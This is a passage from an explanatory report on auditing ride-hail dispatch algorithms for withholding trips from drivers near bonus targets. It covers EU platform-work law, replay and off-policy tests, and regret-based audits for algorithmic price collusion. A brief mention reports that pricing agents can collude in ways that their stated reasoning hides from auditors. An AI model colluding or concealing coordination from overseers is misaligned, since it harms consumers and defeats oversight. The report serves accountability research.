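City regulators could get every driver's records at once. New York and Chicago already require companies to submit trip data, but Calacci and colleagues note that the published data lack details about bonuses and other game-like features. A city that already collects trips and log-on times could also collect the bonus terms and the time of each offer. It could then run the tests itself or let approved researchers run them, without publishing any driver's movements.

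The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires platforms to tell workers' representatives what kinds of data an automated system uses to assign work or set pay, its main parameters and their relative importance, and how a worker's behavior affects its decisions. Platforms must provide this information before they introduce a system or make changes that affect working conditions, and whenever representatives request it.

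If bonus progress were a main parameter in dispatch, the platform would have to disclose it. But learned blocking could still escape notice, because a platform might truthfully list "recent activity" among its inputs without knowing that the software had learned to use it as a proxy for bonus progress.

Representatives don't automatically receive the trip records that the statistical tests require. Platforms must regularly supply figures such as the number of workers, average hours and average income. But workers can have their own data sent directly to a third party for free, which would make it much easier to pool drivers' records. In a case about the directive, courts can also order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

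Under the European Union directive, platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, involve workers' representatives and send them the results. Representatives could ask for the evaluation to include waits near bonus targets. When a platform plans to introduce or substantially change a system, representatives of workers whom the law treats as employees can also bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the reasonable cost. The rights of self-employed drivers' representatives are limited to protecting those drivers' personal data.

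Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), which draws on reporting by the news site EUobserver. Unions fear that some of the other countries will weaken their existing labor laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

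Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, the day before the deadline, that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively," according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's highest court can fine countries that are late. Until a country passes its law, drivers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. They can still request their data, because the EU's data protection law applies directly in every member state.

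## What would a counterfactual audit do?

Trip records can show that drivers near a bonus wait longer than similar drivers nearby, but they contain only the decisions the software made. A counterfactual audit tests what the software would have decided if one fact had been different and everything else the same. For driver A, it would test whether A would have received the trip after completing 20 trips that week instead of 95. Outsiders can only approximate this test, by comparing drivers who differ in as few ways as possible.

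### Phones on a table

In 2024 the media nonprofit More Perfect Union asked seven Uber drivers to put their phones on a table in West Hollywood and watch for offers. Gardner reports in *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room* that Uber offered the same ride to more than one driver 46 times in about 45 minutes. Pay differed in 29 of those cases, and the average gap was $0.12. In a 15-minute test of Lyft, pay differed for 31 of 32 rides, with an average gap of $1.54 between the highest and lowest offers.

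Putting the phones together removes most differences in place and time, but not small errors in location. Uber attributed the gaps to GPS, because pay depends partly on the estimated time to the pickup, according to *Taken for a Ride* (Smythe, 2025). Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* notes that Uber has also said GPS error can make phones side by side seem up to 32 feet apart. Driving 32 feet takes about a second, but an error that puts a phone on the wrong side of a divided road could add a minute, so GPS error could plausibly explain a gap of 12 cents. Lyft's $1.54 gap is harder to explain this way. But the test didn't deliberately vary any fact about the drivers, so it can't show what caused either gap.

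A stronger design starts by measuring how much results differ between phones that should get the same ones. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015), in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, wrote software that imitated Uber's passenger app and ran it on 43 accounts, each contacting Uber every five seconds. They first placed all 43 in the same spot for an hour, then repeated this at other spots. Every account received the same cars, surge prices and estimated waits. They then spread the accounts across downtown San Francisco and midtown Manhattan and recorded four weeks of data.

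In April 2015, accounts in the same area began to receive different surge prices at the same moment. About 90% of these episodes affected only one of the 43 accounts, which could easily have looked like personalized pricing. But the odd price always matched the one from the previous five-minute period. Uber's engineers found that a bug was sending out-of-date prices to random customers. The outside test detected the unequal treatment, but confirming the cause required the company's own records.

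The researchers couldn't run the same test on drivers. Uber required anyone who signed up as a driver to agree not to collect data from the driver app, and the researchers chose not to sign. They also couldn't use the passenger app to count one driver's trips, because it gave each car a new random ID whenever the driver came online.

A company would probably respond to a test of bonuses much as Uber responded to a recent test of passenger prices. In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check prices for the same rides at nearly the same time. Across 30 routes, the median difference between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) objects that screenshots show the time only to the minute while prices can change within seconds, and that dozens of people checking one route can look like a rise in demand. Consumer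 Reports says it could not control for factors such as driver supply, but doubts that such factors substantively affect its findings.

A bonus test could answer much of this by including pairs of drivers with the same bonus status. If their offers differ as much as those of drivers with different status, bonuses don't explain the differences. Uber also objected that Consumer Reports put passengers and drivers in the same room for part of its study, which made pickup distances unrealistically short. That matters for measuring Uber's usual share of the fare, but a bonus test would benefit from having drivers in the same room because their pickup distances would be equal.

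### What outsiders can vary

A researcher can create 43 passenger accounts, but a simulated driver cannot complete 95 trips. Two real drivers, one with 95 trips and one with 20, probably also differ in their hours, recent refusals and any priority score. Several drivers can compare what a trip pays, but only one of them can get it.

Uber's Trip Radar, introduced in 2022, shows the same trip to several drivers, who can bid for it. According to Smythe, an Uber manager said the trip goes to the closest driver, while an Uber blog post said that tapping quickly helps but isn't the only factor. Software therefore still chooses among the drivers who want the trip, and an outsider sees only the result.

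Outsiders have more control over the bonus target, since Uber and Lyft both offer drivers a choice of targets. Suppose two drivers with the same options flip a coin to decide who picks a target of 60 trips and who picks 80. When both have completed 59, they park side by side and record who gets the next offer. Because of the coin flip, which driver is close to a bonus is random.

If both drivers have completed 59 trips and there is no blocking, the one who needs 60 for a bonus should get the next offer about half the time. If blocking halves that driver's offer rate, this falls to a third of the time. About 70 trials would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so ten pairs of drivers could finish in seven weeks. Researchers would have to compensate drivers who pick a less valuable target, and would need to plan carefully to get both drivers to 59 trips at the same time. The test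 would also miss software that uses weekly trips as a proxy for bonus progress, because both drivers have the same number.

An auditor could also build a copy of the algorithm. In *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 81 million Chicago ride-hail trips and used it to estimate what taxi rides would have cost on a ride-hail app. The model's root-mean-square error was $5.35, far more than the 12-cent gap between Uber drivers. A copy also reproduces only the patterns in its training data, and Chicago's public data don't include drivers' progress toward bonuses.

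### Replaying a decision

An auditor with access to the dispatch software can change a driver's bonus progress in it without anyone having to drive. Suppose the software adds the pickup cost, at $0.50 a minute, to the expected bonus cost and picks the driver with the lowest total. Driver A is 3 minutes away and one trip short of a $100 bonus, so A's total is $1.50 for the pickup plus $10 for the expected bonus, or $11.50. Driver C is 7 minutes away with no chance of a bonus, so C's total is $3.50 and C gets the trip.

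The auditor loads the logged decision and changes only A's progress, from 95 trips to 20. A's score drops to $1.50 while C's stays at $3.50, and the trip moves to A. If the software always makes the same choice from the same inputs, this one changed assignment proves that the decision depended on A's bonus progress.

*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a DiDi system that uses a single trained model to match all the waiting requests and free drivers in a batch. The system repeatedly picks the pairing with the highest probability and removes that driver and passenger from the batch. An auditor could not find a bonus term by reading the model's formula, because the model learned how to combine its inputs. But the auditor could still replay a batch with one input changed and see who gets the trip.

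If the software makes random choices, the auditor must reuse the same random numbers. *CascadeLedger* (2026) uses this method on software that decides which AI services to call for a request. It repeats a decision with the same random seed but changes one field that should still be hidden from the software. If the decision changes, the software must have used the hidden field, even if its log has no record of it.

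Before changing anything, the auditor should rerun a large set of decisions unchanged and check that the results match the log. This catches missing inputs and makes it harder for a company to hand over a cleaned-up version of its software. Old versions may well be available. *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiDi keeps numbered versions of another dispatch policy so that it can return to an earlier one if something goes wrong.

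That policy also shows why an auditor has to replay the whole system, not just the final match. It can hold back a driver-passenger pairing for a while in case a better match appears. Its inputs include attributes of the driver, and the current version holds back more pairings that involve low past acceptance rates than the previous version did. Zhang and colleagues do not mention bonus progress. But if a platform did use it at this stage, a replay starting at the final match would miss its effect, because the held pairing would already have been removed.

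*FunnelAudit* (2026), which covers recommendation software, starts at the earliest stage that a change affects and recomputes everything after it. An auditor applying this method to dispatch would recalculate any pay offer, acceptance estimate or holding time that uses bonus progress, then match the drivers again.

Once the auditor knows that progress affects the software's decisions, the audit can measure how often it does so, in which direction, and how much drivers lose. Suppose the auditor replays 10,000 decisions involving a driver near a bonus and changes the driver's progress each time. The driver gains a trip that originally went to someone else in 380 cases and loses one in 20. The software's use of progress therefore took a net 360 trips from these drivers, equal to 3.6% of the decisions. If each lost trip cut the driver's chance of a $100 bonus by 10 percentage points, the drivers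 lost $3,600 in expected bonuses and also spent more time waiting.

The altered inputs also need to be realistic, because a trained model can behave strangely on cases unlike those it learned from. A driver with 20 completed trips but 50 hours of driving and $1,500 in earnings would be very unusual. It is safer to leave A's 95 trips alone and raise the target from 96 to 120. The auditor should also try several values, because blocking to save bonus money should be strongest where one more trip matters most to the bonus. A model reacting to odd inputs would probably show no such pattern.

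Replaying decisions one at a time can greatly understate the harm. In the earlier example with an hour left, A still has a 98% chance of earning the bonus after being passed over once, but no chance after being passed over for the whole hour. To measure the full harm, the auditor has to simulate the rest of the evening, including where each driver goes after each trip.

Ride-hail companies have simulators for this, but they are imperfect. When DiDi replayed its existing driver-subsidy policy in a simulator, the predicted number of daily rides was off by an average of 7.49%, according to *D³-Subsidy* (2026). Liu and colleagues tested GenMatch in a simulator and on live traffic in the same city. The simulator predicted a 1.17% rise in the completion ratio, but the ratio rose 5.37% in the live test. Because the simulator badly underestimated the size of the change, an auditor shouldn't rely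 on simulation alone to calculate what drivers are owed, even though it predicted the right direction.

### Learning from logged probabilities

If the software sometimes chooses at random, its past decisions can show what a different policy would have produced. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. The auditor needs the logged probability, the recorded chance with which the software picked each option, and gives each decision the weight

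weight = probability under the new policy / logged probability

Suppose that in each of 1,000 logged decisions, the nearest driver needed one more trip to earn a bonus, and the software chose that driver with probability 0.2. The 200 drivers who got the trip all earned the bonus, and so did 720 of the 800 who were passed over, so 92% earned it overall.

A bonus-blind policy, which ignores bonus progress, would have chosen the nearest driver with probability 0.8. Each decision that gave the nearest driver the trip therefore gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each of the others gets 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The estimated share who would have earned the bonus is

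(200 × 4 + 720 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 98%

About 60 of the 1,000 drivers therefore missed a bonus because of how the software chose. In real records, the probabilities would vary between decisions, and the weights correct for that.

Large weights make the estimate less precise. In this example, the 1,000 records carry about as much information as 308 decisions made under the bonus-blind policy. If the software had chosen the nearest driver just 1% of the time, each of those decisions would have a weight of 80, and a few of them could determine the result. If it had never chosen the nearest driver, the method would not work.

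This is a serious limit for software like GenMatch. It calculates a probability for every pairing, but those are not logged probabilities, because the software always picks the pairing with the highest one and has zero chance of picking any other from the same batch. A platform would have to add some randomness, for example by choosing at random between two drivers who are almost equally close, and record the odds.

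The auditor could instead train a model that predicts the outcome of each choice, but the estimate is then only as good as the model. Researchers often combine the two methods. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets* (2025) combines them for job and dating sites, where successful matches are rare, and also uses earlier signs of interest. It reports tests on experimental records from a real job-matching platform. For bonuses, an early sign could be whether the driver received an offer within ten minutes, which the auditor would observe much more often than a missed bonus.

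Ride-hailing is harder to evaluate because each trip changes which drivers are free later, and where. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets* (2022) adapts off-policy evaluation to decisions that affect one another across time and place, and applies it to a company's real subsidy data. None of these studies evaluates a dispatch policy that ignores bonus progress, but the methods could be adapted to do so.

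### Hiding bonus status from the software

A live experiment doesn't need a simulator. The platform picks a random half of the drivers who have a bonus at stake and gives the dispatch software a blank in place of their bonus progress. These drivers can still see their progress in the app and earn the bonus, so the only change is what the software receives. If they get more offers than the other half, the software was using drivers' bonus progress to send them fewer offers.

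Drivers share one pool of trips, which complicates the experiment. Suppose 30 drivers near a bonus are the only ones in an area, and 60 requests arrive in an hour. The experiment hides the bonus progress of 15 drivers from the software. The software avoids the other 15 when it can, so they get 24 requests, while the drivers whose progress is hidden get 36, or 50% more. But if the platform hid everyone's progress, each driver would still get two requests on average, the same as if it hid nobody's. The experiment correctly shows that the software uses bonus progress, but it badly overstates how much drivers would gain if the software stopped using it.

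*Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (Bright, Delarue and Lobel, 2022) offers two remedies for this problem. Both rely on the platform's ability, when software does the matching, to calculate how one driver's trip affects the other drivers. The auditor can rerun the matching as if everyone were in one group, then as if everyone were in the other, and compare the totals. Or the auditor can compare the two groups' shadow prices. A group's shadow price is how much the software's total score would rise if one more driver from that group were available. Bright, who worked at Lyft, and colleagues prove that the rerunning method is unbiased as the market becomes very large.

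Platforms can also hide all drivers in a city during some periods and none during others. DiDi already tests its dispatch software by alternating periods this way. Zhang and colleagues used half-hour periods for 28 days (1,344 periods), and Liu and colleagues used one-hour periods for 14 days (336 periods).

Effects can carry over from one period to the next. If hiding bonus progress between nine and ten o'clock lets a driver finish the 96th trip, the driver is no longer near a bonus at half past ten. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops tests for such carryover and points out that longer periods give an effect more time to appear but leave fewer periods to compare. Auditors should choose the length in advance, because choosing it from the results being tested can make the test unreliable.

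*Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) simulated a price change in a ride-hail market, randomized by time period and region. Longer periods reduced the bias in the estimates, but never below 70%. The paper attributes the remaining bias to effects that spread between regions, so an auditor would do better to switch whole cities than neighborhoods.

Half-hour periods work for measuring offer rates, but not for measuring how many drivers miss a bonus, because each driver's week would include both conditions. To measure that, the platform should hide bonus progress for the whole bonus period. Twenty cities over ten weeks would give the auditor 200 city-weeks to compare. If the share of drivers who miss a bonus normally varies by about 5 percentage points between city-weeks, the experiment could detect a difference of about 2 points. It would also include effects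 that build up over many decisions, which a single replay leaves out.

### Retraining without the bonus cost

Hiding an input shows whether the software uses it. To find out whether the software learned to use it because of its objective, the auditor can train a second version with the same data, inputs and training method but an objective that doesn't count bonus payments. If the original passes over drivers near a bonus and the second version doesn't, the likely cause is that the original's objective counts those payments.

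Zhang and colleagues provide a useful model for this comparison. They replaced the hand-written reward that trained DiDi's holding policy with one learned from past trips, and added a filter that discards ambiguous feedback during training. They kept the same type of policy, the same simulator and the same rules for turning the policy's choices into holding times. In the live test, the new version raised completed trips by 0.57% and driver income by 0.64%.

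When they trained a version without the data filter, driver income fell by 0.37% instead of rising, although completed trips still rose slightly. The filter has no stated connection to drivers' pay, so an auditor who changed both the filter and the objective could wrongly attribute the filter's effect to the bonus cost.

Training also involves chance, so one retrained model is not enough. Suppose five versions trained with the bonus cost pass over the nearest driver in 14% to 18% of decisions where that driver is close to a bonus, and five trained without it do so in 5% to 6%. That would be strong evidence that the bonus cost causes the difference. If the two ranges overlapped, the difference between any two models could easily be due to chance.

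The new version can also learn blocking from old records. GenMatch learns how to assign trips from records of completed trips. If earlier software rarely gave trips to drivers who had completed 95 of 96 trips, those drivers would rarely appear in the records. A model trained on them might learn to avoid such drivers even though its objective doesn't include bonuses. The auditor can reduce this risk by training both versions on data from periods when the platform hid bonus progress.

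To test whether the software also learned to delay bonuses, the auditor could train another version that gets no credit for keeping the driver online longer.

### Searching for proxies

If the auditor deletes A's bonus progress and the score stays at $11.50, the software may be ignoring progress or inferring it from other data. Weekly earnings, hours online and trips completed can each indicate roughly how close a driver is to a common bonus target. For example, at Gridwise's average of $15.78 a trip, a driver with 95 trips has usually earned about $1,500 that week, while one with 20 has earned about $320.

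The auditor can start by training a separate model to predict bonus progress from the software's remaining inputs. If that model can usually predict progress to within a few trips, the software has enough information to do the same, though this doesn't prove that it does. The auditor can then replay decisions while changing all the suspected proxies together. If A's score drops to $1.50 only when trips, earnings and hours all change, the software was using one or more of them.

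*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses this approach to check whether hiring software responds to proxies for protected traits. It scores each applicant twice, once with the real inputs and once with the listed proxies neutralized, and flags any decision that changes. A flag proves that the listed proxies affected the decision. But the method can't detect an unlisted proxy, so the absence of flags is much weaker evidence that proxies had no effect.

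Changing A's weekly trip count can also trigger a rule that shares out work by favoring drivers with fewer trips. To check for this, the auditor can replay the decision with A's count set to 105, well past the common target, and see whether A's chance of getting the trip recovers, as it should if the cause is blocking.

With access to the model's internal calculations, the auditor can also look for proxies that nobody thought to list. A common tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict something, such as a driver's bonus progress, from another model's internal numbers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that probes with minimal access perform much better on some models than on others, so a failed probe would not rule out that the software uses bonus progress. If a probe succeeded, the auditor would know where to look but would still need a replay to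 show that the information changes who gets the trip.

### Separating a rule, a learned policy and coincidence

A full replay can distinguish blocking from coincidence, but it gives the same result whether the blocking comes from a written rule or a learned policy. To tell which, the auditor can replay the trained model by itself. If bonus progress changes the final assignment but not the model's scores, the cause is in code outside the model, which the auditor can read.

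| Test | Written rule | Learned policy | Coincidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the whole system | Trip changes hands | Trip changes hands | No change | Unlisted proxies, effects that build up |
| Replay of the trained model alone | No change | Scores change | No change | Rules outside the model |
| Logged probabilities | More bonuses under a blind policy | More bonuses under a blind policy | No difference | Choices the software never made |
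| Hiding bonus status | Offers increase | Offers increase | No difference | Proxies |
| Retraining without bonus cost | Slowdown remains | Slowdown shrinks | Slowdown remains | Habits learned from old records |

"Coincidence" here includes crowding, quiet hours and targets near a driver's usual output. The table assumes that the written rule uses bonus progress and sits outside the trained model. If staff put the bonus cost into the model's objective, retraining will give the same result as in the learned case, even though people made the choice that led to it. An auditor would need documents and interviews to find out whether they foresaw the effect on drivers.

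No single test is enough to clear a platform. If replays with changed proxies found no difference, the algorithm could still be using a proxy that the auditor hadn't listed. If a week-long hiding experiment also found no difference, it would be hard to argue that the algorithm was blocking drivers based on their bonus progress.

All five tests need more than a file of past trips. *AUDITA* (2026), which traces harmful outcomes to particular agents in automated systems, did better than existing methods when it could rerun the system, but only about as well when it had just a static log. With 31% of the agents' communication hidden from the record, the method missed some of the responsibility but never assigned too much to any agent. If the same holds for dispatch, incomplete records are more likely to hide blocking than to produce a false accusation.

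A company can allow these tests without publishing its software. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes that people who receive an adverse automated decision have the right to submit a limited number of changed inputs and see the new results. In its example, a job applicant scores 0.42, below the required 0.60. When she changes her graduation date to one 20 years later, her score rises to 0.71.

A driver would struggle to use such a right, because the app doesn't show the trips that went to someone else. The right would have to be triggered by something the driver can see, such as a missed bonus. The platform could then replay every decision from the driver's last hours online with a different target, and report how many more offers the driver would have received.

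## What do audits for price collusion teach?

Regulators face a similar problem with pricing software. The experiments by Calvano and colleagues showed that algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. US courts generally require evidence of an express agreement, so sellers could keep prices high in this way without breaking the law. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose an audit that requires neither the algorithm's code nor evidence of an agreement. The auditor uses a seller's records to check whether its prices were close to the most profitable ones available, given what its rivals were doing.

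When a rival charges a high price, a seller can usually earn more that day by charging a little less. A colluding seller passes up these profitable price cuts, so an audit can reveal collusion by checking whether a seller has passed them up.

### Calibrated regret

Suppose a seller pays $2 for each item and can charge $4, $5 or $6. Over 100 days, it charges $4 on the 50 quiet days and $6 on the 50 busy ones. The table shows what the seller would have earned per day at each price if rivals' prices had stayed the same.

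| Days | Price charged | Profit at $4 | Profit at $5 | Profit at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 quiet days | $4 | $20 (10 sold) | $12 (4 sold) | $4 (1 sold) |
| 50 busy days | $6 | $34 (17 sold) | $42 (14 sold) | $40 (10 sold) |

For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the best replacement on those days. Nothing beats $4 on the quiet days. On the busy days, charging $5 instead of $6 would have earned $2 more a day, or $100 in total. Calibrated regret is the average gain over all rounds, so here it is $1 a day. In symbols, it is

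max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

where T is the number of rounds, p_t the price in round t, u_t(p) the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and σ a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "$5 instead of $6."

Hartline and colleagues count a seller as non-collusive if its calibrated regret shrinks toward zero over time, which allows for mistakes while its algorithm learns. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do by using certain known algorithms. The standard also lets sellers raise prices at the same time for a good reason. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher.

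By design, the calculation leaves out the kind of retaliation that Calvano and colleagues' algorithms learned. It counts only profit from the same round, so a seller that forgoes price cuts to avoid a price war has high regret. Hartline (2026) argues in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that such behavior may be rational in a repeated game but is not competitive.

### What the seller has to record

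In each round, the seller records the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability its algorithm assigned to each possible price. The auditor doesn't need to see rivals' prices.

The probabilities let the auditor estimate what other prices would have earned, using the same kind of weighting as off-policy evaluation. Suppose that on busy days the algorithm charges $6 with probability 0.9, and $5 and $4 with probability 0.05 each. When it charges $5 and sells 14 items, the auditor counts 14 / 0.05 = 280 sales at that price, and counts zero on all other busy days. Since the algorithm charges $5 on about one busy day in 20, the counts average out to 14, the correct figure.

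The original audit works only if every price has some chance of being chosen in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement, because a seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices. If the algorithm had no chance of choosing a price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price the algorithm could have chosen. This is the most the seller could have sold, as long as a higher price never increases sales.

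Suppose the algorithm in the example sometimes charges $4 on busy days but never $5. The auditor then assumes that $5 would have sold 17 items and earned $51. This assumption raises the estimated regret of charging $6 on a busy day from $2 to $11. Missing data therefore count against the seller, but the seller can correct the estimate by occasionally charging $5.

A seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is no more than twice a target r that the regulator sets. With enough data, a seller whose regret is below the target will almost certainly pass, and one whose regret is more than twice the target will almost certainly fail. Sellers in between could get either result. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

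2 · ln(2k² / α) · (k · p_max / r)² · (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p_max the highest price, π the smallest probability the algorithm gives to any price it might choose, and α the accepted chance of error.

With three prices, a target of 5% of the highest price, and both π and α at 5%, the formula gives about 19 million rounds. Raising π to 20% reduces this to 1.5 million, but the seller would have to pick its price at random 60% of the time. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the number is large and say the audit best suits online markets with frequent sales.

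### Why comparing with one best price is not enough

A weaker standard compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the same price every day. In the example, the seller earned $3,000 over the 100 days. It would have earned $2,700 by charging $4 or $5 throughout, and $2,200 by charging $6. The seller passes this test even though its busy-day price was too high, because the money it made by lowering its price on quiet days offsets the loss.

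Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. Competition would lead to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, but the second seller charges 0.66. The first seller can recognize customers who would pay at most 0.50 to either seller. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned it more, so it passes the weaker test. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

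Sellers can charge high prices and still pass the weaker test, even when none of them has private information. Many algorithms that pass this test score each price by its total profit since the start, so a price with a good early record can stay in use after it has stopped being the best choice. The 2025 paper by Hartline and colleagues proves that a rival can exploit this to get such an algorithm to charge high prices for a substantial share of the time. Both sellers then earn more than they would under competition, and both pass the test. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that there is no limit to how high prices can go under this test.

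### Costs the auditor cannot see

A price that is too high for a seller with low costs can be right for one with higher costs. If the seller in the example paid $2.50 per item instead of $2, charging $5 or $6 on a busy day would earn the same $35. Charging $4 would still be best on quiet days, so the seller's regret would be zero.

The auditor usually knows only a range of plausible costs, and uses the one that gives the seller the lowest regret. If the range includes $2.50, a seller whose true cost is $2 passes despite charging too much. But the same cost has to explain all of the seller's prices. If the cost were above about $3.33, charging $4 on quiet days would no longer be the best choice, so the seller could not justify its prices by claiming a cost of $3.50.

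Hartline and colleagues tested this problem in 100 runs of an experiment in which two Q-learning algorithms set prices for a million rounds. The sellers' costs were 0.10 and 0.20. Most runs ended with prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered costs up to 0.30 plausible.

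Both sellers gave their algorithms their true costs, but the algorithms arrived at prices that would have been competitive for a seller with higher costs. A regulator could investigate what costs are reasonable in that market, or require companies that supply pricing software to record the costs their customers enter.

### A fixed rule or a case-by-case inquiry

US antitrust law has a per se rule, which makes conduct such as price-fixing illegal whatever its effects, and a rule of reason, under which a court considers the conduct's purpose and effects in its particular market. Hartline and colleagues propose a fixed rule that every pricing algorithm must pass the audit, but they would examine costs case by case where the plausible range of costs is wide.

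With a fixed rule, sellers know in advance what they have to do, but a seller can also fail the audit because its algorithm is bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are readily available and a company that wants to make money has little reason to use a bad one.

A city can also ban the software altogether, as San Francisco did in 2024 with rent-setting software. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue against blanket bans on pricing algorithms or on implicit exchanges of information between them. They prefer tests of outcomes, with legal protection for algorithms that pass. They prove that, in some games, a broad class of learning algorithms cannot make full use of what they learn without generating information that is valuable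 to them. The proof relies on specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real markets.

The audit by Hartline and colleagues is based on outcomes, not intent. Suppose a seller secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and the coin selects the competitive one. The seller passes, even if the auditor finds out about the coin. They prove that an auditor who has only the records cannot reliably estimate how the algorithm would behave across all its possible runs.

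An auditor could learn more with access to a frozen copy of each firm's pricing policy. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) have the auditor query these copies to map how the algorithms respond to each combination of prices. In tests on Q-learning algorithms, some features of the map were strongly correlated with collusive profits, including the number of price combinations that lead directly to the prices where the algorithms settle. Querying the policies, like replaying a dispatch decision, tests choices that the records may not contain.

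*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tests of one agent's prices alone can miss coordination between agents. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that reading the agents' stated reasoning can miss it too.

### Extending the audit to dispatch

Hartline and colleagues designed their audit for prices, and extending it to dispatch would need one major change. In pricing, low regret is a sign of innocence because a seller that competes for profit undercuts its rivals, which helps customers. Low regret would not be a sign of innocence in dispatch, because an optimizer that pursues profit has no similar reason to help drivers, and one that is good at blocking bonuses also has low regret on its own objective.

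In the replay example, the objective includes bonus costs. Sending driver A, who is closer but one trip short of a bonus, costs $11.50, while sending driver C costs $3.50. Software that sends C therefore has no regret, and software that ignores the bonus and sends A has a regret of $8. Unless the audit is changed, it would pass the platform that blocks bonuses and fail the one that doesn't.

The auditor should therefore judge the choice against an objective that leaves out bonus savings. Sending A is then $2 cheaper than sending C, so passing over A has a regret of $2. To also detect delayed bonuses, the auditor should use an objective that gives no credit for keeping A online longer by postponing the bonus.

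A regulator, a court or the platform itself would have to decide that saving bonus money is not a legitimate reason to choose a driver. Hartline and colleagues don't face this question, because they can accept the seller's own profit as the objective.

The auditor should also calculate regret separately for decisions that involve drivers near a bonus. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions, and a driver near a bonus is the best choice in 200 of them. If the software passes over that driver in 100 of the 200, at a cost of $2 each time, the average regret is 2 cents across all 10,000 decisions but $1 across the 200.

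As in off-policy evaluation, the platform would sometimes have to choose drivers at random and log each driver's probability of getting the trip. The rule about missing data could carry over too. If the software never gives trips to drivers in A's position, the auditor could assume that sending them would have had the best plausible outcome, with a quick pickup and no cancellation. The platform would then have a reason to collect the missing data.

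The pricing audit treats each round's profit separately, but a dispatch objective would also need to include an estimate of how each trip affects later trips.

A platform might defend passing over A by citing other costs, much as a seller might justify high prices by citing high costs. It can't cite pickup time, since A is closer, but it could say that A is more likely to cancel. If a cancellation costs the platform $10, A would have to be 20 percentage points more likely to cancel than C to justify the extra $2. If the platform can claim that a cancellation costs $40, a difference of 5 points is enough.

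The auditor should therefore set plausible ranges for the costs of pickup time and cancellations in advance, using trips where no driver had a bonus at stake. The platform should have to apply the same costs to every driver. If it normally ignores a 5-point difference in cancellation risk, it shouldn't be allowed to cite one to justify passing over A. A driver who needs one more trip has a strong reason not to cancel, so the platform should have to support its estimate of that driver's cancellation risk with records.

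Judging outcomes has an advantage here because the auditor can treat a written rule and a learned policy the same way. But failing the audit wouldn't prove that a company acted in bad faith, which a driver might need to show in a contract claim.

Even with the right objective, an auditor can detect blocking from regret only when the platform makes a worse match. If A and C are both 3 minutes away and otherwise equally suitable, the software can choose C every time with zero regret. The auditor should also check how often drivers near a bonus get the trip in such ties. If they got only 30 of 100 trips when each driver should have had an even chance, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. In a dense city, several drivers are often about equally close, so a platform could block many bonuses this way while making its matches almost no worse.
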